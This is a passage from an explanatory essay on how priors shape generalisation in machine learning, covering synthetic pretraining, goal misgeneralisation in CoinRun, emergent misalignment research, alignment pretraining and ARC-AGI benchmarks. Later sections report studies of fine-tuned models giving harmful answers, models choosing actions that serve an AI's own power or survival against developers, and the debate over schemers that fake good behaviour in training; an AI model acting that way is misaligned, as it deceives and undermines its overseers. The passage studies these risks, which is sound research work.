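| Sorting rows into classes, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Sorting rows into classes, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

Rescaling can make a small difference in accuracy look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. The difference in speed is easier to interpret. In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight GPUs, but it doesn't need retraining for a new table.

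A prior matters most when data are scarce, and most tables are small. Hollmann and colleagues note that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for comparing methods, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Later versions of TabPFN handle larger tables, with TabPFN-2.5, which the company Prior Labs released in November 2025, accepting up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabPFN's advantage may not hold in every field, though. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a comparison from 2026, found no such advantage in that field.

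### Grammars and compositional rules

Training on synthetic tasks can also give a model some of the expectations that people bring to language. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people a few examples of an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted new combinations of words correctly about 81% of the time. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many similar puzzles, each with its own grammar, so memorising a word's meaning in one puzzle did not help in the next. The transformer did about as well as people and made similar mistakes, partly because the researchers had put human-like mistakes into its training answers. But on an established test of compositional commands, it failed completely when the correct answers were longer than those it had trained on.

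Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (*Nature Communications*, 2025) described a way to install a prior that a network can later revise. They generated many artificial languages from a prior over grammars that build patterns from simple operations such as repetition. They then adjusted a network's starting weights until the network could learn a new language from a short round of ordinary training on a few strings. The network learned such languages about as well as a Bayesian program with a similar prior, and much faster. It could then also train on millions of words of English from conversations with children, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian program. On that English, it did only slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights, as we would expect of a soft prior given plenty of data.

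### Training on random programs

Solomonoff's prior seems an obvious candidate for generating training data, because its definition describes how to sample from it by running random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated data this way, using a minimal programming language of seven instructions. They stopped every program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, since some would otherwise run forever. They proved that the forecasts of an ideal network trained on this data approach Solomonoff's as those limits rise.

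Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted the outputs of new programs better, and some of what they learned carried over to other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate than guessing. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test the networks on real text, pictures or sound.

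Part of the difficulty is that most random programs do nothing interesting. By the researchers' criteria, only 0.02% printed an interesting sequence, which would be about 13,000 of the 64 million. A universal prior includes every computable pattern, but a network in training mostly receives the patterns to which the prior gives the most weight, which are very dull.

The prior stayed universal with Sterkenburg's biased coin, and Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that it also does so under nearly any computable way of choosing instructions, provided that every finite program remains possible and no infinite one has positive probability. They used the programs with interesting outputs to estimate which instructions tend to follow which, and sampling new programs from these estimates raised the share of interesting ones to 2.5%. They had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data. This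 sampling method also reintroduces human judgement, because people decided what counted as interesting.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested this kind of training on real data. He generated the sequences with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. He fed noise into an LSTM with random weights and kept the output, then fed some of that output into further random LSTMs, so that later sequences came from several computations in a row. He trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, then tested how well they predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code without any training on those texts.

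Bloem compared the transformers with a simple model that counts which characters have followed the last few characters in the same passage. The transformers predicted the real data substantially better than this model, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. On most of his artificial tests, some of which follow very short rules, the transformers did worse than the counting model. One test consisted of repeated blocks, each with six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. The second half of each block is completely predictable, but the transformers did not infer the rule.

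A pretrained network that was trained further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code reached its final performance about a million examples sooner than one that started from random weights, and their final performance was similar. The pretraining took 20 million synthetic examples, so the network would save examples overall only after about twenty such tasks. Bloem argues that synthetic examples take only computing to produce, while real ones can run out.

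Bloem's LSTM generator also worked better than Grau-Moya and colleagues' random programs for roughly the same computing time. He suggests this may be because LSTMs use graphics chips more efficiently, or because their inductive biases happen to suit natural language. In the second case, choosing LSTMs would have an effect similar to choosing a good reference machine.

### A generator that learns what to generate

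*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used a second network, the generator, to choose the programs. Both the generator and the network that learns from the programs, the learner, start from random weights. In each round, the generator writes about a thousand new programs in a language much like Grau-Moya and colleagues'. A universal machine runs them, and the learner takes one training step to predict their outputs. The generator receives a reward for each program and learns to write more programs like those with the highest rewards.

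The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Instead, they base the reward on how an output would change the learner's weights, compared with how the weights have moved over the latter half of training so far. An output that the learner already predicts well earns little because it would hardly change the weights. Random bytes also earn little, because they would change the weights in directions unrelated to the learner's recent progress.

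Within 512 rounds, generators had written programs for geometric sequences and for Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found neither kind of program among 164 million random ones.

Neither network trained on real data, though the researchers used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The following table gives losses, in bits per byte, for small learners with a million weights each. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. The middle column shows results from runs in which the researchers randomly reassigned the rewards among the programs.

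| Real data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech recordings, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Self-play clearly beats random programs on every kind of data, but correct rewards explain only part of the improvement. In the middle column, where the rewards no longer match the programs, 60% to 85% of the improvement remains on most kinds of data. Replaying and slightly altering earlier programs may account for some of what remains. The generator is also a neural network, and may tend to produce regular programs even without useful feedback. Correct rewards still make a real difference, especially for photographs.

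In absolute terms, the predictions are still poor. Someone who knew only English character frequencies could predict web text at about 4.5 to 5 bits per byte, and a good language model achieves less than 1. The DNA file contains only eight symbols, so the learner trained on random programs, at 3.02 bits, had apparently learned little more than which symbols occur.

Larger learners did better, at a rate that Cowsik and colleagues could describe with the formula

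loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computing and E is a floor that more computing can't lower. For text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in published studies of models trained on real text. A thousand times more computing would leave about 43% of the removable loss, against 50% to 72% in those studies. The comparison flatters self-play, because its floor is higher. Self-play can teach a network to notice repetition or nesting, but it can't teach it the capital of France. All the learners had fewer than 25 million weights, so whether the trend continues at the size of modern language models is an open question.

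### Narrow and broad priors compared

Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on strings from random grammars, which build nested phrases from up to 16 symbols. This is a human prior well suited to language. These learners beat the self-play learners on text and code, but the self-play learners were substantially better on images, music and speech. Further tests required learners to infer a rule from examples in their input. After enough examples, the self-play learners were almost always right when reversing strings, following operations on a stack and looking up pairs. The learners trained on grammars did well only at looking up pairs, and those trained on random programs showed little ability on any of the tests.

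Models with narrow priors needed far less real data in their own fields. TabPFN can make good predictions from a single small table, and McCoy and Griffiths' network could learn a formal language from a few strings. After self-play, a network with 24 million weights still needed 320 million bytes of training on sound recordings to reach its final performance, 35% less than the 496 million it needed from random weights. On small photographs it needed 421 million instead of 588 million, or 28% less. These figures leave out the computing used for self-play. Unlike TabPFN, the same pretrained network helped with sound, pictures and text.

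The results with random programs suggest that a universal prior isn't always a good choice when builders can't foresee the task, because one with badly chosen weights gave the network little that it could use on real data. Self-play improved on those weights automatically, but people still added ten shortcuts for common operations to the programming language and picked the reward after trying several others. Learners trained on random programs had the same shortcuts, so these don't explain the difference between the two methods, but they may have helped both.

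Models trained on data from a narrow generator fail more abruptly outside its range. A task that the generator never produces has a prior probability of zero, so even an exact Bayesian predictor could not learn it from the examples in its input. Further training can help because it changes the weights, which is how McCoy and Griffiths' network could move from artificial languages to English. TabPFN's weights normally stay fixed, and it will still return a confident-looking prediction for a table quite unlike any its generator makes.

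### Tasks that are rare in training

A broad generator gives every task some weight, but the weight may be tiny. For an exact Bayesian predictor this is only a minor handicap, since a task with a prior of one in a million costs it at most 20 extra bits. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a network that is only slightly worse than exact can do much worse on such a task. Suppose its expected total loss on the generator's data is η bits above the minimum. On a task with prior weight w, the sum of its squared forecasting errors is then at most

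1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η at 0.1, the second term is 0.2 when w is one half and 100,000 when w is one in a million. An exact predictor has no such term. But the extra error is at most 0.07 when averaged over tasks in proportion to their weights, so it would barely show up on a benchmark that samples tasks from the generator.

In the worst case, a predictor with near-optimal expected loss can still fail badly on a particular task. Suppose the task is a sequence whose opening has a probability of one in a million under the prior, and an exact predictor is altered only to forecast 50% for each of the 100,000 symbols after that opening. The opening is so rare in training data that this change adds at most 0.1 bits to the expected loss, but on the task itself the predictor is now guessing at all 100,000 symbols. Li and Teng proved that for a universal prior, errors on this scale are possible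 for infinitely many tasks.

This weakens a standard defence of universal priors. For exact predictors, changing the reference machine adds at most c bits of loss, where c is the length of an interpreter. For a trained network, Li and Teng's bound on the average error also contains a term proportional to 4^c × η, so a 10-bit interpreter could multiply the effect of a small training error by about a million.

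The theorem gives limits, and real networks may stay well within them. It also suggests a remedy. If builders devote a tenth of the training data to an important family of rare tasks, the term η/w for that family becomes η/0.1, which reaches 1 only when η reaches 0.1. But this doesn't help with tasks that nobody foresaw, because builders have to know which tasks are important.

### Inputs that the generator never produces

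Minimizing log loss determines a network's forecasts only for inputs that the generator can produce. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that on other inputs the network "may deviate arbitrarily" from the Bayesian predictor, and that its architecture's own biases determine its behavior.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on binary sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and compared their forecasts with those of an exact Bayesian method. On new sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest transformer's forecasts were practically the same as the exact method's. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact method still worked, LSTMs got somewhat worse, and transformers failed badly, even though all the networks had trained on the same kind of data. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because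 of how they encode positions, since their training included no position beyond 256.

The network's own bias matters even at the training length. There are about 10^77 binary sequences of 256 symbols, and each network trained on about 64 million of them, so by the counting theorem the training examples alone can't explain the transformer's success on new sequences. Synthetic data can turn a network's existing bias into a much more useful one, but Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem on meta-learning implies that it can't supply the first bias.

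Model builders therefore have to choose an architecture that will generalize from the generator's examples in the way they intend. The order of a table's rows and columns is irrelevant, but as with the atoms in a force field, there are far too many possible orders for a network to learn this from examples. Hollmann and colleagues built this symmetry into TabPFN's architecture instead.

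## Studies of generalisation where training leaves the answer open

Two rules can fit every training example and still give different outputs on new inputs. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between them, as in the earlier example of safety training, so the learner's bias determines which one it learns. Researchers can therefore learn about a network's prior by training it on data that both rules fit and then testing it on inputs where they differ.

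### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows its outline and its fur, and a classifier can use either. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet sorted them into 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

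Texture alone is enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of the pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The patch network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original pictures.

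The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training pictures. Texture may have predicted ImageNet's labels better than shape did, so this may not be a pure case of a prior deciding between equally good rules. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the preference. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones, beat the standard version on ImageNet by only 0.6 percentage points. The network trained only on repainted pictures coped better than the standard one with almost every kind of distortion tested, except blurring.

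### Models that tie in testing

Even models from the same training recipe can generalise differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models did equally well on the usual test, but some did much worse than others on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

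Testing such models on more cases from the same source as the training data often can't separate them. Suppose two classifiers disagree on one in 10,000 cases from the hospital that supplied the training data, but on one in five cases from another hospital. A test of 1,000 cases from the first hospital has a 90% chance of containing no disagreement, while 20 cases from the second would almost certainly contain at least one. But the builders will think of collecting those 20 cases only if they already suspect that the camera affects their models' predictions.

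### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on program-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for touching the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

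In one test by Langosco and colleagues, the intended rule, "get the coin", and an unintended one, "go right", earned the same reward throughout training. They suggest that a network may learn the unintended rule because that rule uses simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 89% of 102 trials it went to the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not in shape. Toddlers learning a new noun would more likely have chosen by shape.

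A single system can learn two unintended rules at once. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This is encouraging because those levels also fitted the rule "get the coin if it is near the right-hand end". Once training had ruled out running to the end, the network's bias favoured the intended rule. But in a maze where the cheese had always been near the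 top right corner, the agent kept using location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

Builders can also intervene after the situation has changed. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) continued training in the altered levels without any information about reward there, and learned to go for the coin.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on computer code with security holes. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code, such as "I am bored". The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Other groups produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about sport. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8%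 of answers were misaligned after the medical training, 34.5% after the financial training and 27.3% after the sports training, based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the training subject.

The medical examples fit both a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a general one, "give bad advice". Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why models learn the general rule. For comparison, they needed a model that had learned the narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce this, but adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects did, which showed that the model could represent the narrow rule. The general solution was more efficient, meaning it had a lower training loss for a given size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, meaning its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed the weights.

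Both measures relate naturally to a prior. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves in small steps, so it tends to find a rule that needs only a small change. A rule that survives disturbance also holds across more of the nearby weight settings. The general rule probably needs only a small change because pretraining has already taught the model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Fine-tuning can shift the model towards harmful text in every context, whereas the narrow rule needs the same shift plus a condition that limits it to medicine.

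Changing how training proceeds doesn't seem to reduce emergent misalignment much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. None of the 29 learning schedules they tried gave better alignment at a similar or lower loss, though they tested the schedules on only one model and one subject. They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Part of the effect may therefore be that further training of any kind weakens earlier safety training.

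Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general rule. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity for 822 prompts and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each network that predicted best.

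In more informative tests, they rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when training and test questions no longer shared a format, but rewriting insecure code as advice raised it. They also compared the directions in which different kinds of fine-tuning had shifted one model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04.

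A model trained on bad medical advice therefore learns something broader than medicine but narrower than general malice. This is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' measurements, which explain why training on bad advice affects behaviour beyond the subject of that advice. Distance helps to predict where those effects appear. Li and colleagues' result is useful to developers because the prediction uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

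### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

If pretraining supplies the prior for later training, developers can try to change that prior by changing the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. One model received ordinary web text, and another received text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

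They then asked each model questions that each described a scenario and offered two possible actions, one of which served an AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
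|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text started with only a weak preference. Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. All four models then went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

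Builders could use this method without starting again from scratch. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2% after the further training, close to the 13.2% from adding about ten times as many throughout. The method lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

After the further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit a simple account in which models copy the AI systems described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting, and they trained only one model of each kind. The new prior also didn't protect against emergent misalignment, so a fairly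 small amount of narrow fine-tuning could still overcome it.

### Learning the prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed replacing the network's prior with a person's. As *notes on learning the prior* explains, he thinks that fitting a network directly to data uses the "wrong" prior, and that this makes the network unsafe in new situations. His proposal, "Learning the prior", is to search for a text Z, containing background facts and assumptions, that maximises

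log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives the text Z before seeing the data. The sum runs over the training examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. f is a network trained to predict what a person would answer about x if they took Z as true. Once the search has found the best Z, f uses it to answer the new questions.

We can score two candidate texts on the photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. The first describes a cow's body, and a person gives it a prior of 1 in 8. People using it would give the correct label a probability of only 95% on each photograph, because some of the animals are hard to see. The second says that a picture shows a cow if its lower half is green. A person finds this absurd and gives it a prior of about one in a million, but it fits a little better, at 99%. The scores on 100 photographs, using logarithms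 to base 2, are as follows.

| Text | Prior | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the body | −3.0 | −7.4 | −10.4 |
| Describes the background | −20.0 | −1.4 | −21.4 |

The first text wins, so the system would recognise a cow on a beach. A network trained directly might not.

The human prior is only a soft preference, so after about 290 photographs the second text's better fit would outweigh it. But a third text could describe the body and add that cows in this collection usually stand on grass. People could then use the grass as a clue when an animal is hard to see, and still call a cow on a beach a cow. The method's success depends on finding texts like this.

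The first obstacle is that this search could be far harder than ordinary training. The second is that a person can read only a few pages, so the forecasts might be worse than those of a network that has learned from billions of examples. Christiano suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library, with AI systems helping people to judge it piece by piece. Another network would then have to represent the library, and people would have to trust judgements they couldn't fully check.

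A neural network also still has to predict the human answers. Christiano replies that people can answer a random sample of the new questions, so the network only has to generalise to more questions from the same source. This ensures good answers on average, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters, and the builders must already have the new questions. *Imitative Generalisation*, which was written with Christiano's help and explains a simplified version, calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

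### Does it matter how many bad goals fit?

In CoinRun, one obvious unintended rule fit the training data. For an advanced AI system, a great many unintended goals might fit, and people disagree about whether the large number of such goals is a reason to expect the system to learn one. The dispute is mostly about schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later.

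*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that almost any long-term goal could lead a capable model to scheme, while a model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would get high reward, so training would probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

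Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parody counting arguments with the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Practically all of those functions are useless on new sums. Judged by that count, the network should fail, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

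The parody succeeds against the strict version of the argument, which treats every goal as equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems showed that a network that learns can't have a uniform prior over functions. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay from May 2026, adds that "equally likely" has no fixed meaning until someone says what to count. It uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked how often a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is one third if we pick the line's two ends at random, one half if we pick its distance from the centre, and one quarter if we pick its midpoint.

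Defenders of counting can reply by weighting the goals instead. Suppose one intended goal and 1,000 unintended ones fit the training data. If the learner's prior gives the intended goal a weight of 2^−10 and each of the others 2^−30, it favours the intended goal by about 1,000 to 1. If we swap the weights, it favours the unintended goals by about a billion to 1. The number of goals matters in both cases, but the weights matter much more. The experiments with random parameters showed that a network's prior over functions is very uneven.

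A network's bias towards simplicity need not favour the intended goal. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values are complex, so a network with this bias may learn a simplistic and dangerous substitute. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. For example, networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its habits of behaviour.

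Both sides can find support in CoinRun. The agent learned an unintended rule when training left the choice open. But a reader who reviewed Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to correct it, although astronomically many odd rules still fitted those levels too. Others replied that this remedy wouldn't work on a schemer, and they seem to be right. Moving the coin helps because "go right" then earns less reward. A capable schemer would give the rewarded answer in every training example, so no such example could lower its odds, and whether training produced a schemer would depend entirely on the prior.

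The counting argument therefore shows that the training data can't settle whether training produces a schemer, which is a reason for uncertainty but not for expecting one. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained by roughly the methods of 2023, a figure he described as a gut estimate. Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Neither estimate is based on a measurement like that of Soligo and colleagues, who trained a model to follow each of two rules and compared the weight changes each rule required.

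## Benchmarks of tasks the developers have not seen

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew in advance which two rules they were comparing, but a test of generality needs tasks that are new to the system's developers as well as to the system. François Chollet, who drew that distinction, published a set of puzzles in 2019 meant as such a test. The puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, have had two successors, and by late 2026 the best AI systems scored above 95% on all three benchmarks. What those scores show about generality depends on where the systems got their priors.

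### Skill that builders can buy

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can raise it to any level with priors or training data. An extreme example is a program that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, later released for ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of simple video games. The program scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had recorded, and it would be useless on any other game. Training data can inflate scores less visibly, since a system trained on millions of similar games will already have seen games like most new ones.

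Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. His full formula also weights different tasks and training histories, but in simplified form it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Apart from skill, each quantity is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the fraction that the system contains at the start. If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits, and specifying it takes only 200 bits given a copy of the system, the priors are 0.8. Experience is the fraction that the training data adds to what the system already contains. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the system in its starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases.

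The replay program contains the whole solution from the start, so its generalisation difficulty and measured intelligence are both zero. If two systems reach the same skill and face the same generalisation difficulty, the one that needed twice as much relevant information from its builders and its training scores half as much.

Nobody can calculate this measure, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and it would be hard even to estimate how much of a puzzle's solution a large language model contains. Chollet therefore tried to control the priors by making puzzles in which knowledge beyond a short list wouldn't help.

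### One small puzzle

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but this invented puzzle uses grids with a single row, where 0 is the background and the other digits stand for colours.

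| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 3 0 7 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Second pair | 0 4 0 6 6 6 0 0 | 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 |
| Third pair | 1 0 1 0 1 0 2 2 | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 |
| New row | 5 5 0 8 0 8 0 8 | ? |

By the counting theorem, the three pairs alone leave all 100 million possible answers open. After two pairs, a solver might infer that the most common colour fills the row. The third pair rules this out, because it has three 1s and only two 2s. Someone who treats touching cells of the same colour as one object will notice that the colour of the longest object always fills the row, and will fill the new row with 5s. A solver without the concept of an object could express the same rule, but its program would first have to define runs of matching neighbours, so it might choose another rule that fits.

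The puzzles allow only core knowledge as priors, such as objects, simple geometry and counting. Facts about history or the meanings of words are no help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public training puzzles together use every core knowledge concept a solver will need. Each puzzle has its own rule. The foundation has kept 240 of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles unpublished. It uses 120 of these to test commercial models, which requires sending them to the companies' servers, and keeps the other 120 for a competition in which entries run without internet access.

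Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so the games lack many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues removed from theirs. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, the designers checked that games were different by asking whether one program, half the length of two separate programs, could solve two of them. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This is a practical test for the shared information that Kolmogorov complexity measures in theory.

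### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse, even as the models and their training text grew. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

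Scores rose once systems used more computation on each puzzle. In 2024, networks that adjusted their weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included the public puzzles in o3's training.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. People need about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an older puzzle. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that three other teams passed 85%.

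ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few moves an agent makes. If a fairly efficient human player needs h moves to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that finishes a level in twice as many moves as the person earns 25% for it, and later levels count for more than early ones. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many moves as the person, so finishing a level earns at least 4%. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, so the models of that time were failing nearly all the levels, not just finishing them slowly.

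The table shows later results on the hidden games. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while an adapter uses features that the model's developer provides.

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Company's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
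| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results and was presumably obtained with Anthropic's adapter. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal.

A score of 100% is well above typical human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

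The score doesn't account for other resources. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, and nobody counted the text and practice problems Astra had trained on. In Chollet's terms, ARC-AGI-3 measures skill and the experience a system gains within a game, but not the system's priors.

### The harness as a prior

OpenAI investigated Sol's low score of 7.8% in July and traced much of it to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could keep at most 42 screens. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized the older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model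 produced a sixth as much text.

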